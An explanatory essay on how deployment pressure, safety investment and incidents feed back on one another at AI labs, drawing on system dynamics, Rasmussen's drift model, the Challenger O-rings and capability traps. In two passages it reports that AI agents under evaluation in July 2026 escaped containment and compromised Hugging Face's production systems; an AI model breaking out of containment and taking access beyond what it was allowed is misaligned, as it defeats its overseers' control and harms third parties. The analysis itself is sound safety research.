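# How deployment pressure, safety investment and incidents affect one another in AI labs

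## Background: feedback loops and the quantities involved

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeatedly decide when to release a model, how much to test it beforehand and what to change after something goes wrong. Each decision affects the next. A lab that cuts testing short to keep up with a competitor may cause an incident. Managers may then restore the testing, or responding to the incident may occupy the staff who would have done it. When competition pushes a lab to release faster, do the incidents that follow lead it to test more or less?

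*System dynamics* is a method for explaining how something behaves over time by the structure around it: what accumulates, how fast, which effects feed back to their causes, and after what delay. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, an introduction for managers, contrasts this with explaining events as a chain, in which sales fell because a competitor cut its prices, and the competitor cut its prices because of something earlier. Such a chain leaves out how the result of one decision becomes part of the situation that the next decision has to deal with. Sterman adds that different people in the same structure tend to behave alike. If that applies to AI labs, replacing a hasty chief executive with a careful one may change less than outsiders expect.

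### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub, and a *flow* is the rate at which it fills or drains. In an AI lab, the set of working safeguards is a stock. Engineers add to it when they write a new test or train a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The stock shrinks when experienced staff leave, or when a new model makes an old test useless. People reason poorly about even the simplest stocks. Sterman reports that graduate students at an elite business school scored 46% on average when asked to draw the water level in a bathtub from graphs of the inflow and outflow. Inferring from a lab's rising safety budget that its safeguards are improving would be the same mistake, because the stock can still shrink if the lab loses safeguards faster than the budget pays for new ones.

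A *reinforcing loop* is a circle of causes in which a change causes further change in the same direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one in AI research. Human researchers and AI systems together produce more efficient algorithms. Those algorithms, combined with computing power for training, produce more capable AI systems, which contribute to the next round. Shortages of human labour, computing power or data could break the loop. Without such limits, a reinforcing loop produces exponential growth, or exponential decline if the first change was downward. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, warn that exponential growth starts slowly, so people may notice it only when it is too late to control.

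A *balancing loop* counteracts a change and pushes a quantity towards a goal. Suppose a lab tolerates a certain share of harmful requests getting past its filters. When the share rises above that level, engineers retrain the filters until the share comes back down. A larger gap leads to a larger correction, so the quantity moves quickly at first and more slowly as it nears the goal.

A *delay* is the time between a cause and its effect. For example, users may need months to find out how to misuse a new model, so the incidents a lab sees this month partly reflect choices it made much earlier.

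Delays can make a balancing loop miss its goal. Marais and Leveson give the example of a ship veering to one side of a narrow channel. The helmsman turns the rudder, but a heavy ship does not change course at once. Under stress, even an experienced helmsman may mistake the slow response for no response and turn the rudder further. When the ship finally turns, it heads for the opposite bank. If the helmsman keeps over-correcting, the ship swings from side to side and may run aground.

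A lab can do the same with its staff. Suppose an invented lab can run 60 safety evaluations a month and wants to run 100. Each month its managers order enough hires or cuts to close half the gap. If each order takes effect the next month, capacity rises to 80, then 90, then 95, and settles at 100. If each order takes three months instead, the managers see a capacity of 60 three times in a row and order 20 more each time. Capacity reaches 100 in month four and keeps climbing to 130, because hires from earlier orders are still arriving. The managers order cuts, which also arrive late, and by month twelve capacity is down to about 78. The managers use the same sensible rule in both cases, but it ignores hires and cuts that they have ordered and that haven't yet taken effect. Sterman cites research in which people commonly ignored delays even when they knew how long the delays were.

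### Policy resistance

Such structures often produce what Sterman calls *policy resistance*, the tendency of a system's reactions to weaken or defeat a measure meant to improve it. One of his examples is low-tar cigarettes. Smokers who get less nicotine from each cigarette smoke more of them, take longer drags and hold the smoke in their lungs, so they take in more carcinogens and carbon monoxide. An equivalent for AI would be a better safety filter that leads a lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Sterman's other examples come from health care, fisheries, flood control and many other fields, but they are all failures, so they don't show how often measures succeed. Resistance can also be partial, and a measure is still worth taking if the reaction cancels only a third of its benefit.

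### The quantities

Seven quantities recur in any account of how pressure, safety work and incidents affect one another in a lab.

| Quantity | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment pressure | The commercial, strategic and internal forces that push a lab to release sooner | Neither stock nor flow: other quantities set it from moment to moment |
| Safety investment | The money, staff time, computing power and calendar time a lab gives to preventing harm | Flow |
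| Safety capability | The tests, safeguards, knowledge and trained people that safety investment builds | Stock |
| Safety margin | The distance between how a lab operates and the point at which serious harm becomes likely | Stock |
| Incidents | Events in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a safety limit | Flow, when counted per month |
| Near misses | Events that could have caused serious harm but did not | Flow, when counted per month |
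| Incident rate | Incidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as use or releases | Ratio |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Other commercial forces favor caution. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that releasing risky models could damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, which might matter more to it in the long run than the next quarter's market share. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's safety investment. Commercial deployment pressure is what remains after these forces partly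 offset one another, and it can differ between two labs in the same market.

Safety investment and safety capability are easy to confuse, since companies and journalists often use spending as a measure of protection. The difference shows up once the stock has a drain. Suppose that a fixed share of a lab's safety capability goes stale each month:

change in capability per month = capability built that month − (capability ÷ useful lifetime in months)

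A lab that builds 5 units of protection a month, each useful for 24 months on average, will settle at 120 units. If new models arrive twice as fast and the useful lifetime drops to 12 months, the same investment sustains only 60 units, half the original protection. The equation is an assumption about AI labs, but modellers of other hazardous industries use the same form. *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* simulates high-risk installations such as chemical plants and aircraft. In its model, an organisation's understanding of common failures grows with each failure it experiences and declines as people leave and forget, so fewer failures also mean less learning.

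The idea of a safety margin comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety scientist. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, apply it to hospitals. They picture an organisation as a point that moves within three boundaries: economic failure, an unbearable workload, and accidents. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the point away from the first two boundaries and so towards accidents. Only accidents show unambiguously where the accident boundary lies, so organisations draw their own line short of it. In this picture, a near miss crosses the organisation's line without reaching the accident boundary. AI labs have less information than hospitals for deciding where to draw that line. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that developers of a new technology set their safety standards while already deploying it, with no accumulated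 operating experience to base them on.

Definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have occurred, which affects incident counts. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* requires harm. As reproduced on the website beSpacific, it defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise defines incidents by their effects. According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD has a separate term, *AI hazard*, for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is close to a near miss, but it also includes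 standing conditions in which nothing has yet happened.

The table's definition of an incident is wider than the OECD's because it includes broken safety limits. Barkett and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own report, describe how AI agents under evaluation in July 2026 escaped their containment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. This was an incident under both definitions. If engineers had stopped the agents after they escaped but before they compromised anything, the event would have been a hazard under the OECD's definition, but both an incident and a near miss under the table's.

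Because AI use grows so quickly, the number of incidents can rise while the rate per use falls. If incidents double from 10 to 20 a month while use quadruples, the rate halves. An engineer could fairly conclude that the system has become safer, but the public has suffered twice as many incidents, and newspapers and legislators are likely to respond to the increase.

### How the loops connect

Six loops link these quantities:

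- *Drift* is reinforcing: a shortcut that causes no visible harm becomes normal practice, and the next shortcut starts from there.
- *The capability trap* is reinforcing: urgent repairs take staff away from prevention, which leads to more urgent repairs.
- *Incident response* is balancing: an incident prompts the lab to invest in safety, which makes further incidents less likely.
- *The confidence trap* is balancing, with a long delay: a quiet period convinces people that the danger has passed, they relax the safeguards, and incidents return.
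- *Rivalry between labs* is reinforcing: one lab's faster releases raise the pressure on its competitors, whose faster releases raise the pressure on it.
- *Outside pressure* is balancing: harm to the public leads customers, courts and governments to demand more caution, which reduces the harm.

A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of links (including zero) in which more of one thing means less of the next, and balancing if that number is odd. In the capability trap, more urgent work means less prevention, and less safety capability means more urgent work. Those two links make the loop reinforcing. In the confidence trap, more incidents raise perceived risk, which leads to stronger safeguards, which reduce incidents. Only the last link reverses direction, so the loop is balancing.

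Calling a trap balancing does not imply that its outcome is good. The documentation for the confidence-trap simulation labels all five of its loops balancing, including one that is a version of drift. That loop is balancing because the decline in safety eventually leads to a disaster that prompts a correction. The operator slowly trades safety for productivity, a disaster follows, the industry re-examines its practices, and safety rises again.

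Incident response and the confidence trap are much the same feedback loop running in opposite directions. Incidents raise perceived risk and strengthen safeguards, and a lack of incidents has the opposite effects. Safeguards strengthen faster than they weaken. According to Cook and Rasmussen, a painful, well-publicised accident usually moves an organisation's safety line inwards in a single step, while a long quiet period lets it move gradually back out. Both the large correction and the slow loosening can therefore come from people who are paying attention to the evidence.

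Incident response can also create a reinforcing loop, for instance when managers punish the staff closest to a failure and everyone else learns to hide problems. Marais and Leveson call recurring patterns like this safety archetypes. Whether incidents correct a lab's course depends on the strength of each loop and the length of its delays, so the diagram alone cannot settle it. The balance between loops can also shift over time. Sterman gives the example of a new product, whose sales grow exponentially through word of mouth until few potential buyers remain and saturation slows growth. He argues that when several loops interact, intuition generally fails and people need simulation to work out the result.

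### What the models of AI labs rest on

Researchers began modelling AI labs directly only in recent years and have fitted few of these models to data. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early study of a race between AI developers, used a model because there was not yet enough data. It assumed that following safety procedures has a cost, while skipping them lets developers move faster but risks a disaster that wipes out their gains. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* still found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

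Several theoretical models appeared in 2026. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses how competing firms divide their resources between speed and safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines two firms that choose whether to race or pause as their systems outgrow what safety research can handle. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates the size of the incentive to race over a calibrated "takeoff", a period of very rapid AI progress. Calibration means choosing a model's numbers so that they look realistic, which is a weaker check than comparing the model's output with what companies actually did.

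Some of the new work uses behavioural data from volunteers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so, which is a small-scale version of the rivalry loop. A model fitted to the results matched the direction of the change in their choices when the experimenters raised the risk to the participants themselves. The volunteers had no shareholders or safety department, so the size of the effect may be different in companies.

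Barkett and colleagues studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and found the same organisational pressures in AI development. They acknowledge that because all of these cases ended in disaster, the cases can show how such pressures operate but not how often they lead to failure.

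## How pressure to release wears down safety margins

The picture of an organisation moving between economic failure, unbearable workload and accidents comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997). Rasmussen wanted to know why severe accidents kept happening despite so much effort to design safer systems. Accident reviewers often named human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases, but he thought this explained little. People at work practically never follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, but people were probably also breaking rules when no accident happened.

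### Two pressures and a boundary nobody can see

People have some freedom in how they do any job, and they use it to try small variations. Rasmussen compared these to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. On their own, the variations would have no overall direction, but managers favour those that save money and staff favour those that save effort. Practice therefore drifts towards the accident boundary, which Rasmussen called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. If crossing it is irreversible, an accident may follow.

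People miss this drift partly because hazardous systems, such as chemical plants and ships, have several layers of defence so that no single failure causes a disaster. If someone skips one check, the other layers hold and nothing visible happens. But colleagues in other departments may be skipping checks too, for equally good local reasons, and whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on what the others are doing. Rasmussen concluded that when pressure to cut costs dominates, layered defences are likely to decay systematically.

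One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Trucks routinely carried excess loads, and the ship took on too many passengers. Operations managers put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where it needed a different docking procedure. People in separate departments made these choices at different times to save money, and none of them could easily see the combined effect. He thought that preventing the last error before such an accident would very likely only postpone it until another ordinary error occurred. An AI lab that relies on pre-release tests, filters and monitoring of users has a similar structure. The team that shortens the tests may be relying on the monitoring team, which may in turn be relying on the tests.

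An organisation that can move suddenly also needs to keep a wider margin from the boundary. Cook and Rasmussen describe a hospital so full that staff routinely began operations in the hope that an intensive-care bed would come free. In one case, another patient's condition worsened, so the bed stayed occupied and the surgeons had to call off an operation on a patient already under anaesthetic. Without slack, a small event in one ward can push the whole hospital a long way at once. By the same logic, a lab that has drifted close to the boundary through many small updates could cross it with one large jump in capability.

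Rasmussen doubted that a wider margin would last, because people adapt to it. Anti-lock brakes, for instance, can make drivers less careful. Safety campaigns counteract cost pressure only while someone keeps them going. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He argued that working close to a known limit may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably.

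*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, because drift is predictable, organisations working on AI should make specific people responsible for watching for early signs of it. Finding reliable signs is harder. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful measurements of a software system are shares of a whole, such as how engineers divide their effort. When one share rises, another has to fall, so standard anomaly detection can confuse a harmless trade-off with growing risk. Software also changes so fast that a monitoring system may be out of date before the rare event it should catch happens.

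Rasmussen's evidence came largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, but some organisations apparently stay safe under the same pressures. Cook and Rasmussen describe "high reliability" organisations that keep their safety line fairly fixed and share an accurate view of where they stand relative to it. Their examples, American commercial aviation and nuclear power, are both closely regulated.

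### Drift in a simulation

Morrison and Wears (2021) turned this picture into a system dynamics simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) built on the simulation and describe its structure in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*. Morrison and Wears merged the economic and workload boundaries into a single efficiency boundary and placed everything on one vertical axis, where higher means safer. The accident boundary lies at the bottom. The organisation's operating point, its own safety line and the efficiency boundary lie above it and can move. In system dynamics terms, all three behave like stocks.

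Two balancing loops keep the organisation's operating point between a safety line and an efficiency boundary. Safety pressure pushes it up when it sinks towards the safety line, and efficiency pressure pushes it down when it rises too far. Two reinforcing loops lower both limits. When the organisation crosses its own safety line without an accident, people conclude that the new level is acceptable and lower the line, which weakens the safety pressure. Managers also get used to the savings and come to expect them, which lowers the efficiency boundary and increases the efficiency pressure.

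A hypothetical example shows how lowering the line can lead to an accident. Suppose that accidents happen below 25 on a safety scale from 0 to 100, and that a lab sets its own line at 50. Every three months, a rushed release falls 8 points below the line. Each time no accident follows, managers lower the line by a quarter of that distance, or 2 points. The first rushed release reaches 42. The ninth reaches 26, still without an accident, and the tenth reaches 24. The lab's line is then at 32, still above the accident threshold. Each of the ten releases fell 8 points below the line in place at the time, so a manager who compared each release only with the current line would have seen no deterioration.

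In a range of scenarios, Morrison and Wears's simulations reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described, including periods when an organisation runs a very high risk of catastrophe. The simulations show that these loops are enough to produce drift in a model without negligence or bad luck, but real organisations may not contain loops as strong as those the modellers assumed.

Nizar and colleagues extended the model to shipping companies, whose managers work on shore while the crew is at sea. They again separated workload from efficiency, so that cost pressure raises the crew's workload and an overworked crew takes shortcuts that it may not report. They ran the simulation 100 times with managers who could not see these shortcuts and 100 times with managers who could. Over ten simulated years, companies averaged 8.6 accidents when managers could not see the shortcuts and 5.0 when they could,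 or 42% fewer. In one-year simulations the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, but individual runs varied so much that a company could hardly have told the difference from its own record. These numbers come from assumptions, since Nizar and colleagues did not fit the model to any shipping data.

### The *Challenger* O-rings

Drift towards danger can seem reasonable to the people involved. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reconstructs how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint. Their designers had not expected the gas to damage them at all, but it did so as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers documented the erosion openly, analysed it and judged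 that the shuttle could fly again. Each safe return then seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety norm as normal because it has repeatedly not led to disaster.

In an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, described how officials had calculated a safety margin for the shuttle's O-rings. On a flight a year before the accident, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were never meant to erode, so the erosion was a clue that something was wrong and couldn't be used to calculate a margin.

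On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because of the freezing forecast. Barkett and colleagues emphasise that engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then, after repeated delays, anyone who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. The commission found that O-rings had shown heat damage on only 3 of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above, but on all four launched in colder weather. The participants in the debate about temperature had compared only the flights with damage, which hid this pattern. The safety boundary was hard to see, but NASA and Thiokol had better information about it than they used.

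Vaughan argued that NASA's managers were experienced people who believed the launch was safe, and that their organisation kept giving them reasons to believe it. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

### Why near misses fail to warn

In Vaughan's account, people learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, even though only chance had prevented a failure. Both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager who failed.

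In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the danger felt smaller to these people, but that they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choices therefore may not reflect a sensible inference that a system that has survived several scares is sturdier than it looked, and giving a lab's managers more accurate probabilities may not change their decisions much.

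Leaders can influence whether staff recognise near misses. According to Design World, a study of NASA coauthored by the business professor Peter Madsen found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the importance of the project. This is another way that deployment pressure can lead to drift. If an AI lab's leaders talk mostly about release dates, its engineers may count a near miss as a success and never report it.

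### Measured effects of pressure in other industries

Researchers have also looked for the effects of pressure in routine statistics, which aren't limited to cases that ended in disaster. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used workplace injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to compare companies that just met or narrowly beat financial analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers in the first group are the most likely to have cut costs to reach the target. In years when a company just met or narrowly beat its forecast, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness, compared with one in 27 in other years, a difference of roughly 12%.

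Companies on both sides of the target had lower injury rates, so general financial trouble or rapid growth cannot easily explain the result. Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which resembles how cost pressure leads to shortcuts in the shipping model. The association was weaker where unions were stronger and where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more. The number of injuries therefore depends on who pays for them and who can object, as well as on the pressure itself.

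Drug approval is closer to the release of an AI model, because a reviewer has to decide by a certain date whether a product is safe enough for the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under such deadlines since a 1992 law introduced them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning label.

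These figures are much less certain than they look, though the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Withdrawals are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the underlying data in a letter to the journal. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) later found more safety problems, again, among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. Difficult applications may also take reviewers until the deadline, in which case some of those drugs would have caused problems on any schedule.

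Both studies concern pressure from a sharp threshold, either a profit forecast or a legal date. AI labs face such thresholds when they announce a launch or want to release before a competitor does. Much of the pressure on them is more diffuse, so its effect is harder to measure.

### Testing time at AI labs

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, in "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time", that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which was released in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which was released later in April 2025. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the process, attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models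 thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

Both accounts can be true. An automated test may do in an hour what took a person a week, so the length of the testing period is a poor measure of how much testing took place. However, automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a new model has dangers that people discover by using it for a long time, running known tests faster does not make up for the missing months.

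The older schedule would be hard to keep at OpenAI's recent pace of releases. The company released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-5.1 on November 12, 97 days later, and GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days after that. At one release a month, a lab that tested every model for six months would be testing about six at any time. It would need roughly six times the testing staff of a lab that released twice a year, or it would have to reuse results from one model to the next. Reuse is reasonable if the models differ little, as the version numbers suggest. But small updates can add up to a large change, which testers may miss if they compare each model only with the one before, like the manager who compared each release with the current standard.

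Testing can still stop a release, so short testing periods do not mean that the tests are a formality. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal safety tests. No public data series shows how many days or staff hours labs have spent testing each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change at OpenAI in 2025 was part of an industry-wide trend.

### Drift or learning?

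Barkett and colleagues make the broadest case that AI labs are in the same position as NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and match each to AI development.

| Mechanism | In an earlier accident | In AI labs, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed schedule shifted the burden of proof onto engineers who urged caution | Rivalry between labs, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
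| False assurance from past success | Each safe return made O-ring erosion look more acceptable | People treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, even as models become more capable |
| Structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy block the flow of warnings | Operators at Three Mile Island handled anomalies informally, without systematic reports | Safety teams work apart from product teams and leaders, and may lack the authority to change a release |
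| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the regulator nominally oversaw | Labs define, conduct and enforce their own evaluations |

The evidence for these parallels is uneven. The last is the easiest to check, since labs publish their safety policies and the results of their own tests. The claim that the burden of proof has shifted in AI labs has much weaker support. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for it, and three, published between 2014 and 2018, predate the present commercial competition. As evidence of structural secrecy, they cite researchers who left labs and publicly complained that products came before safety. These researchers have first-hand knowledge, but those who were satisfied with how their lab handled warnings had less reason to leave or speak out.

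They also cite the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The incident shows that containment can fail during testing. It would count as normalization of deviance only if staff had already seen smaller escapes, explained them and carried on, as happened with the O-rings.

Such a history can be hard to recognise even in the records, because an organisation that was learning from experience would also leave a trail of reasoned, documented revisions. Boeing first designed MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, as a minor system for rare situations. During development, engineers gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change passed an assessment.

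Barkett and colleagues admit that this ambiguity affects their own argument. They write that safety researchers' departures, revisions to labs' safety frameworks and the gap between benchmark scores and safety in real use are all consistent with drift, but also with organisations adapting under difficult conditions. OpenAI's shorter tests fit both readings too. Barkett and colleagues add that people who work on AI are more aware of the risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They believe awareness is not enough when the structure stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

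They suggest a partial way to tell whether labs are learning or drifting. If labs are learning, their policies should change after new safety information, and the thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If labs are drifting, their policies should change after competitive events and become more permissive. The test works best when safety information and competitive events come at different times. They often coincide, because a competitor's new model is both a commercial threat and new evidence about what AI systems can do. A lab that loosens a rule a week later could cite either as its reason.

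## How urgent work crowds out prevention

Safety capability can decline even if nobody relaxes a standard. A lab's staff may all agree that a new test is worth building and still never build it, because something more urgent comes up every week. This is the capability trap from the list of loops above. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) developed the idea from field studies of manufacturers, so applying it to AI labs is an analogy.

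### Working harder and working smarter

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) starts with a process that falls short of its target, such as a production line that makes too few usable parts. Managers can close the gap by getting people to *work harder*, through overtime or closer supervision, which raises output immediately but only while the extra effort lasts. Or they can get people to *work smarter* by finding out why parts fail and removing the cause, which raises the output of every later hour.

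Working smarter builds process capability, a stock that declines as machines wear out and procedures become outdated. Raising it takes a few months for a simple machine and can take several years for something as complex as product development.

Once people can't work any more overtime, they find more time for production by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. This seems harmless at first because capability does not drop right away. Later, breakdowns become more common, output falls short again and people skip even more maintenance. In Repenning and Sterman's simulations, a company that switches to working harder sees output rise and then sink below its starting level. If it switches to working smarter instead, output falls at first because people have left production to work on improvements, but the company ends up permanently better off.

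The equivalent in an AI lab might be a team that plans to build a monitoring system but spends the month patching *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Each patch solves a real problem, but without the monitoring system, the team will still learn about the next jailbreak from users.

The same loop can also improve matters, since fewer breakdowns leave more time for prevention. Landry and Sterman, in *The Capability Trap*, explain why this happens less often. Urgent work automatically takes time from prevention, but the time prevention saves goes back into prevention only if managers decide to put it there. They may prefer to cut staff or raise targets. A lab whose better safeguards save it a month of repairs could use that month to release its next model sooner.

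People who know that prevention is worthwhile still have reasons to put it off. Defective parts are easy to see on the factory floor, while their causes are hidden in the machinery. An hour of repair has a fairly certain result, but an hour spent looking for a cause may produce nothing. Accounting systems record the value of the materials in a defective product, but not the defects that prevention avoided. An engineer at a car company made the remark that became the title of the 2001 article, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened."

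### What happened at Du Pont

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. Repenning and Sterman trace such results to cost cuts that began with the 1973 oil crisis. Managers had to repair critical pumps that broke, so they saved money by cutting planned maintenance. More pumps then broke, and managers moved mechanics from planned work to repairs. Operators who had fallen behind on production also became less willing to stop a working machine for servicing.

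A team led by Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a system dynamics model of the problem. In the model, performance had to get worse before it could get better, because the plants had to pay for planned maintenance while still paying for breakdowns, and had to shut down working equipment to service it. The team turned the model into a role-playing game so that employees could experience this dip in a few hours. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

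| | Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 | 23 comparable plants that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in time between pump failures, per doubling of operating experience | 12% | 5% |
| Average change in direct maintenance costs | −20% | +7% |

Plants were not randomly assigned to the programme, so those that adopted it may have had better managers to begin with. Still, the comparison group makes it unlikely that a general improvement in the industry explains the result. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme's expansion. A team member had expected that managers would take people away as soon as the problems declined, and that the problems would then return.

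Ledet later worked with a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, where the dip was large, with maintenance costs rising by 30% in the first six months. A manager judging the programme on cost alone would have cancelled it then, but managers who had played the game expected the increase and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

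### Why managers blame people

In their 2002 paper, Repenning and Sterman compare two programmes that the same general manager led at a US carmaker's electronics division. One cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other introduced a new way of developing products and failed to achieve most of its objectives. At the pilot factory, manufacturing time more than halved in the first year, so workers soon saw that the changes helped. Development projects lasted years, so any benefits would take longer to see, and engineers had to learn the new process while meeting their old deadlines.

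Managers blamed the second failure on engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers said they had no time. Most of the engineers liked the new process, and one hoped to work someday on a project that used it.

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers' experience often seems to confirm this kind of mistaken belief. Suppose that a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week, and its manager thinks people are slacking and increases the pressure. People save two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only that output rose by six hours' worth, so it looks as if people had six hours to spare rather than two. When capability declines months later, the manager concludes that people are slacking again.

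Pressure also gives staff a reason to hide problems. At one company, engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping a colleague's would be discovered first. When managers later found out, they trusted the engineers even less and monitored them more closely, which took up more of the engineers' time.

Leaders at an AI lab can easily see whether a model launched on schedule, but they have no record of a test that nobody had time to write. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October 2026 essay that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) covers his account and OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. According to Reuters'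 *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson described "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge.

That approach could be a capability trap or a sensible way of learning, depending on whether staff have time between launches to remove the causes of the problems they patch. Landry and Sterman warn that many downward spirals have nothing to do with neglected capability. For example, a company that raises prices when demand falls may lose still more customers. To show that a lab is in a capability trap, someone would need records of how much time urgent work had taken from prevention. Robinson's account is one insider's judgement that staff have little time for prevention.

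### Harmless above a tipping point, ruinous below it

Shortcuts don't always lead to a downward spiral. If they did, few companies would survive, because shortcuts are common. In a survey of finance chiefs and chief executives, 78% admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Yet most large accounting studies find that companies that meet profit forecasts tend to perform better. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) uses a model to explain how both can be true.

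The simulated company divides a fixed amount of effort between earning revenue now and building capability. Capability builds up and erodes in the same way as safety capability in the background section. Revenue depends on both capability and current effort. In the simulations, the best long-run policy gives half of the effort to each. When revenue falls below what investors expect, managers move effort out of capability and into revenue. The strength of their response ranges from 0, where they ignore the shortfall, to 2, where they try to cancel it completely. At a strength of 1 or less, the company always recovers. Above 1, it recovers only if its capability is above a certain level, called the *tipping point*, and keeps declining if its capability is below that level.

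Rahmandad and colleagues set the response at 1.5 and exposed the company to two temporary revenue shocks. After a 25% fall, managers shifted effort and capability sank, but both revenue and capability returned to normal once the shock ended. After a 30% fall, managers followed the same rule, but capability kept declining after the shock ended.

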